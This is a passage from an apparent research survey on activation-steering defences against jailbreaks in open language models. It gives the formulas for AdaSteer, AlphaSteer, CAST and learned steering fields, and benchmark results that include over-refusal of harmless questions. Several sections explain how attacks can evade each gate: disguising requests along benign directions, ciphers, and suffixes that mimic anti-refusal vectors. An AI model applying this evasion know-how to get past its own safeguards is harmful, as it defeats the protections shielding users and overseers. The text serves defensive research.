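This rule alone would be a poor defence, because harmless requests are far from refusal too. In the toy model, a harmless request at (1, 0) would get a strength of 0.75, more than either harmful one. Similarly, among the requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered, ordinary instructions had an average position of −51, further from refusal than GCG jailbreaks at −26, and got slightly more rejection steering (0.09 compared with 0.08).

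AdaSteer therefore measures a second position, along a harmfulness direction $d_H$ that runs from answered harmful requests to answered benign ones. The further a request is towards the benign end, the larger a second coefficient, $\lambda_c$, which counteracts the first:

$$s(h) = \lambda_r d_R + \lambda_c v_H, \qquad v_H = d_R\,(d_R \cdot d_H)$$

On Llama, this second coefficient separates ordinary instructions, where it averaged 0.22, from GCG jailbreaks, where it averaged 0.01. Without the second term, the share of harmless but alarming-looking questions that Llama answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%.

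*AdaSteer* presents this as steering along two directions. But the bracket in the formula for $v_H$ is a single number, so $v_H$ is just $d_R$ rescaled. The method takes two measurements and uses them to set one strength along one line:

$$s(h) = \big(\lambda_r + (d_R \cdot d_H)\,\lambda_c\big)\, d_R$$

A jailbreak can therefore defeat AdaSteer in two ways. It can place the request where the fitted line gives a smaller $\lambda_r$ than is needed to stop the attack. Or it can make the request look benign along $d_H$, so that $\lambda_c$ cancels the steering from $\lambda_r$.

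### A map that vanishes on benign activations

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' method, computes the push by multiplying the activation by a matrix:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix $\Delta$ should make $\Delta h$ zero for a benign activation $h$, so that the model behaves as before, and equal to the refusal direction $r$ for a harmful one. The method meets the first condition by construction and approximates the second by regression.

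For the benign condition, $N$ collected benign activations, each with $d$ numbers, form the columns of a matrix $H_b$. The null space of $H_b$ consists of every vector $x$ perpendicular to all of these columns, so that $x^\top H_b = 0$. If every row of $\Delta$ lies in this null space, then $\Delta H_b = 0$, and none of the collected activations is steered.

$H_b$ has one column per prompt, which makes it large, so Sheng and colleagues work with the $d \times d$ matrix $H_b H_b^\top$. It has the same null space. If $x^\top H_b H_b^\top = 0$, then

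$$0 = x^\top H_b H_b^\top x = \lVert H_b^\top x \rVert^2$$

and a vector of length zero is the zero vector, so $x^\top H_b = 0$ as well. The converse is immediate. The eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the eigenvalue of each shows how much the benign activations extend along it. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero are the ones that benign activations never use. Put these eigenvectors, each of length 1, into the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and define

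$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$$

Multiplying an activation by $P$ keeps only its part in the null space and deletes the rest. In particular, $P H_b = 0$. Sheng and colleagues then write $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$, where $\tilde{\Delta}$ can be any $d \times d$ matrix. Whatever values it has, $\tilde{\Delta} P H_b = 0$, so the fit to harmful activations can't break the benign condition. The steering rule becomes

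$$h' = h + \lambda \tilde{\Delta} P h$$

Next, collect harmful activations as the columns of $H_m$, and let $R$ be a matrix of the same size in which every column is $r$. The regression looks for the $\tilde{\Delta}$ that brings $\tilde{\Delta} P H_m$ closest to $R$, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting:

$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}} \; \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P \rVert^2$$

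Write $X = P H_m$ for the filtered harmful activations. Setting the derivative to zero, and using $P P^\top = P$, gives

$$(\tilde{\Delta} X - R) X^\top + \alpha \tilde{\Delta} P = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde{\Delta} = R X^\top \big(X X^\top + \alpha P\big)^{+}$$

The plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. The solution takes one calculation and no gradient training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the whole fit took 90 seconds.

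In the toy case, suppose all benign activations lie on the first axis, at points such as (1, 0) and (3, 0). Then

$$H_b H_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only direction with a zero eigenvalue is (0, 1), so $P$ deletes the first number and keeps the second. The one harmful training request, at (1, 2), becomes (0, 2) after filtering. The target is $r$ = (0, 4), so without the penalty the regression learns to double the second number. With $\lambda = 1$:

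- The harmful request at (1, 2) gets the full push of (0, 4) and moves to (1, 6).
- A benign request at (3, 0) gets no push.
- A disguised harmful request at (3, 0.2) gets (0, 0.4), a tenth of the push, and moves to (3, 0.6). It is still far below 3, so the model answers it.

With a penalty of $\alpha = 1$, the regression would multiply the second number by 1.6 instead of 2, and the push at (1, 2) would shrink to (0, 3.2).

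The formula also has a consequence that its size obscures. Every column of $R$ is the same vector, so $\tilde{\Delta}$ is $r$ multiplied by a single row of numbers, and the rule reduces to

$$s(h) = \lambda\,(w \cdot h)\, r$$

for some fixed vector $w$. In the toy case, $w$ = (0, 0.5). AlphaSteer therefore scores each activation with $w \cdot h$, which is near 0 for benign inputs and near 1 for harmful ones, and multiplies the refusal direction by the score. Like AdaSteer, it pushes along one line with a strength that is a linear function of the activation. The main difference is that AlphaSteer chooses the function so that it vanishes on benign data. The score can also be negative, in which case the push points away from refusal.

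The table compares the push under each rule in the toy case. The AdaSteer column uses only the rejection measurement, with the formula $\lambda = (3 - y)/4$.

| Activation | Constant push, λ = 1 | CAST, θ = 0.5 | AdaSteer, rejection term only | AlphaSteer, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Harmful, padded with innocuous text (4, 2) | (0, 4) | none | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
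| Harmful, disguised (3, 0.2) | (0, 4) | none | (0, 2.8) | (0, 0.4) |
| Benign (3, 0) | (0, 4) | none | (0, 3) | none |

Padding defeats CAST here but not AlphaSteer, because $P$ removes the first number before it can affect the score. The disguised request is harder to handle. AdaSteer's rejection term pushes it enough, but pushes the benign request next to it even more. A second linear measurement can't easily cancel only the benign request's push, because the measurement is almost the same at (3, 0) and (3, 0.2).

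Real benign activations leave few directions completely unused, so Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as the null space. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate therefore ignores about 1,640 of the 4,096 directions. These contained between 96% and 99% of the squared length of benign test activations at each layer, so a benign prompt still gets a small push from the remainder.

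The 60% is a compromise. Treating only 10% as null protected more of the benign activations but also filtered out more of the harmful signal, and Llama withstood 82% of attacks instead of 92%. At 99%, Llama withstood nearly all attacks but solved only 33% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, down from 84%. Reducing the benign data from about 14,000 prompts to 3,000 also lowered the average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness from 67.3 to 52.9.

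Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tried a related projection with less success in *Don't Lose Focus*. They steered the queries that attention heads use to look up earlier tokens, and removed from the steering vector the main directions along which those tokens' keys vary in ordinary tasks. Removing directions that account for as little as 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect. AlphaSteer avoids this problem because $P$ filters the gate's input activation and leaves the push $r$ intact. Still, the gate can't detect any part of a harmful signal that lies in the protected directions.

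To get past AlphaSteer, an attack therefore has to lower $w \cdot h$, either by shrinking the part of the activation that benign prompts don't share or by expressing the request in directions that benign prompts share. The steering weakens in proportion to $w \cdot h$, so even a partial reduction helps the attacker. Against CAST, a small change has no effect unless it moves the similarity across the threshold.

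### A learned steering field

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, replace the linear rule with a small neural network $f$ that assigns each activation a single number, which one can picture as a height. The training makes refused requests high ground. Steering takes $K$ small steps uphill:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\, \nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

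The gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest at $h$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The direction and strength of the push can both change with $h$, so Chen and colleagues call it a field. Linear steering is a special case. In the toy example, the height $f(x, y) = y^2$ has the gradient $(0, 2y)$, so one step with $\eta = 1$ gives the same pushes as AlphaSteer.

A network can do things that the linear rule can't. It could be flat at (3, 0) and steep at (3, 0.2), for example, and so leave the benign request alone while pushing the disguised one hard. It will only learn this if the training includes something near (3, 0.2). The training minimises

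$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(h_{\text{other}})] - \mathbb{E}[f(h_r)]}_{\text{make refusals high ground}} + \underbrace{100\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(h_b)\rVert^2}_{\text{flatten benign areas}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(h_j)\rVert^2}_{\text{steepen jailbroken areas}}$$

plus a penalty that discourages slopes above 1 between the refusal activations and the rest. Here $h_r$ stands for activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses, $h_b$ for benign ones, $h_j$ for jailbroken ones, and $h_{\text{other}}$ for the last two together. The weight of 100 makes flat benign areas a much higher priority than steep jailbroken ones.

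The jailbroken activations are synthetic. Chen and colleagues take the activation of a refused request and add a vector to it:

$$h_j = h_r + R v$$

They look for directions $v$ that, when added at one layer, change the activations at a later layer consistently across prompts, and they penalise directions that resemble each other. They choose a size $R$ large enough to alter the model's behaviour without making its output nonsensical. Many of these directions act like jailbreaks. Of 512 directions for Llama-3-8B, an average of 148 per prompt made the model give a harmful answer, and for a Mistral model the average was 267.

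Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the directions $v$ to produce jailbroken activations where the slope of $f$ is too small for steering to work. The second updates $f$ to make it steeper at those activations while keeping it flat in benign areas. Over time, this extends the field into regions that the original prompts never reached.

The defence fails where the field slopes too gently, either because the activation lies among benign ones or because training never simulated anything like it. Chen and colleagues suspect that training misses encoded text such as Base64 and ciphers, whose activations may be hard to simulate by adding a vector to the activation of a refused request. An attacker can also try to produce an activation too far from the field's high region for the steps to reach it. With the 20 steps of size 0.05 used on Llama-3-8B and slopes of about 1, steering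 moves an activation by at most about one unit. More steps extend the range but make the model refuse more borderline harmless requests, and the gain in protection diminishes somewhere beyond 16 to 32 steps.

The extra flexibility may help only a little. On the Mistral model, using 20 linear steps instead of one reduced GCG's average StrongReject score from 8.1% to 7.5%, and replacing the linear rule with the network reduced it to 7.1%.

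### What the designs learn from

The designs also differ in the data they use and the part of the prompt they measure. For CAST, the table lists the settings used in *PatchBench*.

| Design | Data | Where it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical | Prompts that show true refusal and false refusal | Nowhere at run time |
| Jailbreak Antidote | Benign and harmful prompts | Nowhere at run time |
| CC-Delta | 2,020 pairs of a plain harmful request and the same request in one of five jailbreak templates | Nowhere at run time; vector computed from the request's tokens at one middle layer, such as layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B |
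| CAST | Pairs of safe and unsafe prompts for the gate; 100 benign prompts and 100 pairs of refusing and complying endings for the push | All prompt tokens, at one layer chosen by search |
| AdaSteer | Plain harmful requests, refused and answered; harmless requests; a small set of jailbreaks for adjustment | Last token of the prompt; pushes at every layer and token |
| AlphaSteer | About 14,000 benign and 2,000 malicious prompts, of which 1,000 come from a jailbreak collection | Last token of the prompt, at several middle layers |
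| Learned field | 500 ordinary prompts, 500 borderline prompts and 1,000 plain harmful requests; no jailbreaks | Last token of the prompt, or third from last on Llama-3-8B, at one layer between 12 and 16 |

CAST's gate learns to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones using plainly worded examples. Zhao, Guo and colleagues argue that this is why it misses jailbreaks, which are designed to resemble benign requests. CC-Delta and AlphaSteer use real jailbreaks directly, AdaSteer uses a few for adjustment, and the learned field uses simulated ones. A gate is most likely to recognise attacks that change activations in ways its data already covers.

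The four designs that measure the input also use only prompts to learn what to detect. None of their examples come from partway through a harmful answer, where an attacker who can prefill the reply makes the model start.

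## What do different jailbreaks change inside the model?

A gate can detect a jailbreak only through the activations it produces, and a single-message jailbreak can produce two different patterns. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful and answer it much as it would a harmless one, or it may still represent the request as harmful without this triggering a refusal.

In the first pattern, if a disguised request lies among harmless ones, like the request at (3, 0.2) in the toy example, a gate sensitive enough to catch it will also steer harmless requests. In the second pattern, the gate can still detect the harmful signal, but only at tokens where that signal survives, and several designs may check the wrong tokens.

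### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Telling the patterns apart requires separate measurements of harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues average the activations of harmful requests and of harmless ones at the last token of the user's message. They then check which average a new activation $h$ is closer to, across all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

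If the two similarities were 0.8 and 0.6 in every layer, the score would be 0.2, which is on the harmful side. A second score measures refusal the same way, using refused and accepted requests at the last token of the chat template.

To check that the two scores measure different things, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly", a word of agreement, if the request was harmful and "No", a word of refusal, if it was harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction (the harmful average minus the harmless average) to harmless requests changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it as "No". The comparison is somewhat uneven because the refusal direction had little effect until the researchers also added it to the question's tokens. Still, the difference in results would be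 hard to explain if both directions carried the same information.

Models also differ in how readily harmfulness leads to refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, close to the 100% achieved with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B.

### What each kind of attack hides

Zhao and colleagues also used $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ as a detector, computing its averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken each model. The table gives the share of these prompts that still scored as harmful.

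| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasive rewrites | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes mostly follow the second pattern, which fits Arditi and colleagues' earlier finding that a suffix drew attention away from the request and suppressed refusal. Rewrites often follow the first pattern, but some may have become less harmful, which the researchers' phrase matching would not have detected. Templates never evaded the detector on the Llama models but did so nearly half of the time on Qwen2.

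Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked more closely at templates. They wrote four, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer, and tested them on four open models with 520 requests from one benchmark and 400 from another. Average refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% to at most 10.4%. The researchers also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Without a template, the average difference between the two sets of activations is a vector $r_0$, and inside the template it is $\delta$. They measured how much of the original difference survived as

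$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r_0}{r_0 \cdot r_0}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means it has no component in that direction. For example, if $r_0$ = (0, 4) and $\delta$ = (3, 1), then $\rho$ = 4/16 = 0.25, and most of the difference now lies in a different direction.

When the template got the model to stop refusing, $\rho$ in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request's tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens just before the answer. For requests that the model still refused, $\rho$ over those template tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. Part of the change could come from the system message, which the researchers removed from the roleplay prompts but not from the plain ones. However, Gemma-2-9B doesn't accept system messages, and it showed the same drop, from 0.80 to 0.11.

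Where the drop occurs matters for steering defences because AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and the learned field all read activations at or near the end of the prompt. On Gemma, the difference between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer shrank to a quarter of its usual length, so a gate there would have a weaker signal whichever direction it used. That signal might still be enough, since AlphaSteer reads there and stopped most attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

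Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, using directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. At layer 27 of 32, successful attacks left quite different traces:

- DAN, the persona template, kept the harmfulness signal and lost the refusal signal.
- PAIR, which rewrites the request, pushed the harmfulness signal below that of harmless prompts but raised the refusal signal.
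- CodeAttack, which puts the request into a programming task, lost both signals and landed close to harmless prompts.

With PAIR, the model answered even though the refusal signal was present, which doesn't fit either pattern neatly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts. PAIR is harder to classify on this model because its harmfulness signal was moderate to high in one analysis and negative in another.

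The harmful signal can also return once the model starts writing. Chua and colleagues measured activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer and found that DAN and PAIR answers clustered with other harmful answers. CodeAttack answers moved away from harmless ones but reached only an intermediate level. A gate that checks only the prompt can't use this signal.

When encoded text produces no harmful signal inside a model, the model may simply have failed to decode it, so the missing signal isn't evidence of a successful disguise. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and that none of the models tested could decode ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. Even Qwen2.5-14B gave answers with a harmfulness score above 0.3 to only about 21%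 of 150 harmful requests in Base64. CodeAttack is a clearer example of the first pattern because the models did produce harmful answers.

A model that can read a cipher may still represent harm in enciphered text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on models trained to use character-level ciphers. The probes were built on the same models before the cipher training, but they still reached an AUROC of about 98.85%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing. These probes use the whole exchange, including the answer, so a gate that uses only the prompt might do worse.

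Prefilling leaves the request alone, and the harm likewise stayed readable while models complied in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026).

### Does changing the signal change the answer?

A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the prompt fixed and see whether the answer changes.

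Chowdhury and colleagues first added back the part of the harmful–harmless difference that the template had removed, at the tokens just before the answer. With the best settings, the model refused every request again. This was an exploratory test, since they computed the correction from the same requests they tested it on.

They then ran a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B with 258 held-out pairs of requests. In prompts containing a roleplay scenario, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one middle layer with those from the same prompt without the scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not reproduce the effect. Putting the three heads' outputs from scenario prompts into prompts without the scenario raised the rate by 20.5 points.

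These heads therefore account for much of the scenario's effect. The experiment doesn't establish that they act by weakening the harmfulness signal, because the evidence for that is still only correlational. Steering against the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma.

To link the harmfulness and refusal signals, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activated both directions, in the prompt and in the answer. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. This is consistent with the idea that jailbreaks exploit the gap between harmfulness and refusal, but the training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may explain part of the drop.

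In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026), a theoretical argument explains how such a gap can arise. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the input most increases refusal. Remove from it everything that would also change the model's reading of harm:

$$R = g - \text{proj}_U(g)$$

Here $U$ is the set of input directions that affect the harm reading, and $\text{proj}_U(g)$ is the part of $g$ that lies in $U$. If $R$ isn't zero, moving the input against $R$ lowers refusal without changing the harm reading, at least for small steps.

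Suppose the harm reading of an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_1$, the refusal score is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the model refuses at a score of 3 or more. Then $g$ = (1, 0.5) and $R$ = (0, 0.5). A request at (4, 2) has a refusal score of 5. Moving it to (4, −4) lowers the score to 2, so the model answers even though the harm reading is still 4.

Training could close the gap completely only by making refusal depend on harm alone. This would arguably constrain the same attention and MLP components that the model needs for ordinary answers. The argument assumes that inputs can vary smoothly, but a real attacker has to choose whole tokens and may not be able to move the input exactly against $R$.

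### Do jailbreaks overlap with harmless requests?

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence for overlap. The researchers recorded the last token's activation in Vicuna-7B for 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks came from seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Activations for plain harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers, and no straight line separated them. Jailbreak activations moved away from those of the other harmful prompts, starting in the early layers, and formed their own regions. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks stayed within the harmful region.

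Gao and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements to small samples. When they repeated one analysis with its original 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the two types separated cleanly and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 of each, the two types no longer separated cleanly, and about half of the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side.

However, their overlap comes from two-dimensional maps, and points that overlap on a map can be separate in the full space. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) look identical when only the first two numbers are plotted. A gate can use thousands of numbers, so it might separate prompts that a map can't. Vicuna also has weak safety training, which may make its harmful region less distinct than a newer chat model's.

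In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven attacks on five models and also found that the activations of jailbreak prompts moved towards those of safe prompts. They conclude that jailbreaks distort the models' representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues explain similar findings at the last template token differently. Activations there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse, so a jailbreak and a harmless request may look alike only because the model is about to answer both.

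Other researchers have found that jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model's activations. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compressed the activations of eight models into a few patterns and found that jailbreak and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that a harmfulness probe trained on 3,600 prompts, including some attacks, reached 76% accuracy in early layers and 93% in later ones.

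Kadali and Papalexakis found similar jailbreak patterns in base models, which have had no safety training, so their classifier may partly detect the unusual wording of jailbreak prompts rather than harm. A gate that relied on it could steer harmless roleplay and miss a harmful request in ordinary language. The researchers don't treat the separability of these patterns as evidence that they cause jailbreaks to succeed. When they skipped the layers where the patterns were strongest in a Llama model already modified not to refuse, they blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Since that model no longer refused, skipping layers may have worked mostly by disrupting its answers.

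The choice of harmless prompts can also create or remove an apparent overlap. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that tracks how uncertain the model's predictions are from layer to layer. The detector separated harmful prompts well from everyday requests, but much less well from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

A detector can also miss kinds of harmful text that its examples don't include. Zhao and colleagues' detector for Qwen2 caught only 20.0% to 50.9% of each category in a different collection of unsafe text. After they added a small number of examples from that collection, it caught 83.3% to 94.7%. The model's activations already contained the information needed to detect the harm, but the average of the detector's original examples didn't represent it. These figures cover only unsafe text, so they don't show whether false alarms also rose.

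Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the test data. The clearest remaining differences are between attacks. Within the same Llama model, DAN preserved the harmfulness signal, PAIR reversed it and CodeAttack nearly erased it. The choice of layer doesn't explain these differences, because Chua and colleagues found that PAIR's signal was negative in nearly all layers and CodeAttack's was near zero throughout. The effect also depends on the model, as Qwen2's result for templates shows.

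The choice of layer mainly affects how easily a gate can detect the signal and distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. A gate in a middle layer may therefore measure a mixture of the two and give a weaker reading when a jailbreak suppresses only refusal.

### Can a suffix imitate a steering vector?

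If a defence steers towards refusal, an attacker wants an input that pushes the activations the other way. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tested how closely a suffix can reproduce the effect of adding a vector. The suffixes were meant to produce nearly the same activations as the vector just before the model's answer. As with GCG, only the search for a suffix requires white-box access.

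Akar tested two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing, on four models of up to four billion parameters each. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B when each prompt had its own suffix.

| Behaviour | Prompts | With the vector | With a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 30 | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Uses no refusal phrase | 22 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Gives a harmful answer, according to a classifier | 22 | 50.0% | 27.3% |

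For German, the suffix had nearly the same effect as the vector. For refusal, the suffix removed refusal phrases slightly more often than the vector but produced harmful answers only about half as often, on 6 prompts instead of 11. Without a suffix or vector, the four models gave harmful answers to between one and three of the 22 prompts. Suffixes that imitate the vector weren't clearly better than an ordinary attack. On Qwen3-1.7B, they succeeded on 9 prompts, while standard GCG succeeded on 11.

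The study shows that text can partly reproduce an anti-refusal vector. None of the models had a steering defence, so the study doesn't show that text can cancel the effect of one. An attacker facing a steered model would have to overcome that effect as well.

Akar also made German suffixes intended to work on many prompts and tested them on other models. A suffix made on Llama-3.2-3B worked on 95% of prompts on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. One made on Gemma-2-2B worked on 65% of prompts on an older Gemma of similar size, but on only 5% on the larger Gemma-2-9B. When another language model rewrote the Gemma suffix as readable text partway through the search, the result worked on all 30 test prompts on Gemma-2-9B. This may be due more to ordinary instruction-following than to shared activations, because most chat models will follow a readable instruction to answer in German. Instruction-following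 is less likely to help an anti-refusal suffix, because safety training teaches models to resist instructions not to refuse.

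## Does steering stop jailbreaks prepared in advance, and at what cost?

The best steering defences stop about nine in ten jailbreaks prepared in advance on open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They can also make a model refuse harmless questions, but how often is harder to determine. The same defence can appear to cause almost no extra refusals or to cause them on about a fifth of harmless questions, depending largely on which harmless questions the researchers ask.

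### How many attacks AlphaSteer stops

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on 100 questions from AdvBench, a common collection of plainly worded harmful requests. They turned each question into seven kinds of jailbreak, giving 700 prompts per model. Five of the attacks were AIM, AutoDAN, GCG, PAIR and ReNeLLM. The other two were Cipher, which hides the request in a code, and Jailbroken, a handwritten attack that relies on encodings such as Base64. GPT-4o classified each answer as a rejection or a jailbreak. The researchers optimised prompts through the steering only in a separate experiment.

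Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that failed with no defence, then with CAST, then with AlphaSteer.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 92 / 92 / 100 | 25 / 25 / 100 | 0 / 91 / 100 |
| AutoDAN | 48 / 51 / 99 | 2 / 27 / 100 | 5 / 74 / 98 |
| Cipher | 0 / 67 / 63 | 1 / 33 / 100 | 0 / 80 / 100 |
| GCG | 58 / 99 / 97 | 22 / 96 / 100 | 75 / 83 / 100 |
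| Jailbroken | 75 / 81 / 92 | 71 / 91 / 95 | 68 / 66 / 99 |
| PAIR | 45 / 96 / 98 | 19 / 99 / 88 | 17 / 37 / 91 |
| ReNeLLM | 28 / 96 / 100 | 4 / 100 / 98 | 8 / 80 / 99 |
| Published average | 48.0 / 80.6 / 91.9 | 20.6 / 67.3 / 97.3 | 24.7 / 73.0 / 98.2 |

(Some published averages are slightly off. The Llama entries average 49.4% without a defence and 92.7% with AlphaSteer.)

On Llama, AlphaSteer was much weaker against Cipher than its average suggests. It stopped 63 of the 100 Cipher prompts, compared with 97.7% of prompts from the other six attacks. The 37 Cipher prompts that got through account for almost three quarters of its 51 failures on that model. With only 100 prompts, the true rate at which it stops Cipher could be anywhere from about 53% to 72%. The measured rate also depends on the judge, because the safety classifier Llama Guard rated every Cipher answer as safe, even those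 from the undefended model. AlphaSteer stopped every Cipher prompt on Qwen and Gemma, but only 76% on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

AIM already failed 92% of the time on Llama with no defence, so steering had little room to improve on that. ReNeLLM is much better evidence that the steering works, because its failure rate rose from 28% to 100%.

CAST's results vary widely between attacks. On Qwen, it stopped all the ReNeLLM prompts and 99% of the PAIR prompts, beating AlphaSteer on both, but only 25% of the AIM prompts, the same share as with no defence. On Gemma, it did well against AIM and badly against PAIR. The threshold CAST uses to decide whether to steer probably explains much of this variation. Prompts built from one template have similar activations, so they tend to fall on the same side of the threshold, and CAST steers either most of them or hardly any.

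### What the protection costs

Sheng and colleagues measured the cost with four tests. XSTest and GSM8K appeared earlier. MATH500 contains harder mathematics problems, and in AlpacaEval a judge compares the steered model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means they are equally good. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Safe XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH500 solved | GSM8K solved |
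|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| Refusal direction on every input | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9% | 84.8% | 47.3% | 43% | 81% |
| Surgical | 82.8% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 48% | 80% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |

AlphaSteer barely reduced performance on these tests. The drop on XSTest was three questions out of 250. The gain on GSM8K was also three questions, out of the 100 the researchers sampled, which is too small to show that steering helps with arithmetic. Results for the other models were similar. The share of XSTest questions answered fell from 97.2% to 95.6% on Qwen and from 82.0% to 79.2% on Gemma, and neither model lost more than two points on either mathematics test.

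Other researchers' tests of ordinary ability are slightly less favourable. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaSteer to 12 models and measured performance on six tasks, from judging grammar to solving maths problems (GSM8K). The models kept 94.5% of their original performance on average, compared with 89.7% when the researchers adjusted the refusal-related vector without AlphaSteer's projection.

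The unconditional refusal direction looks so destructive partly because it is applied so strongly. An operator could steer more weakly, accepting less protection in return for less damage. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares three strengths of plain refusal steering and settles on the middle one, which added about 10 percentage points of over-refusal on XSTest. Without a gate, though, the operator can only reduce the damage by giving up some protection.

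CAST shows the opposite pattern. It answered almost as many XSTest questions as the undefended model, but all three models solved none of the mathematics problems when using it. Testing only on XSTest would have missed this failure. These zeros reflect one calibration of CAST, and it can do better with another. In *PatchBench*, where the researchers tuned the gate themselves, CAST lowered the same Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.07 points. But good calibration isn't guaranteed. Kasliwal and colleagues set a limit of 10% on harmless requests refused, and CAST exceeded it in several of their 30 combinations of model and harm category.

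### AdaSteer's results

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on the same three models with six of the same attacks. In place of PAIR they used requests translated into other languages. The share of attacks that failed rose from 44.6% to 91.9% on Llama, from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma. (The paper prints 38.1% for undefended Llama, which doesn't match its entries.)

With AdaSteer, 75% to 88% of Cipher prompts failed, up from none on the undefended models. Its protection against other attacks was uneven. It stopped 78% of Jailbroken prompts on Qwen, but on Gemma it did slightly worse against GCG than no defence, stopping 86% of prompts when 90% had failed without it.

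Unusually, AdaSteer made two of the models answer more harmless questions. On XSTest and OKTest, another set of safe questions that look risky, the average share answered rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on Llama and from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen. An increase is possible because the researchers fitted AdaSteer's second coefficient, the push away from refusal, to harmless questions the models had wrongly refused.

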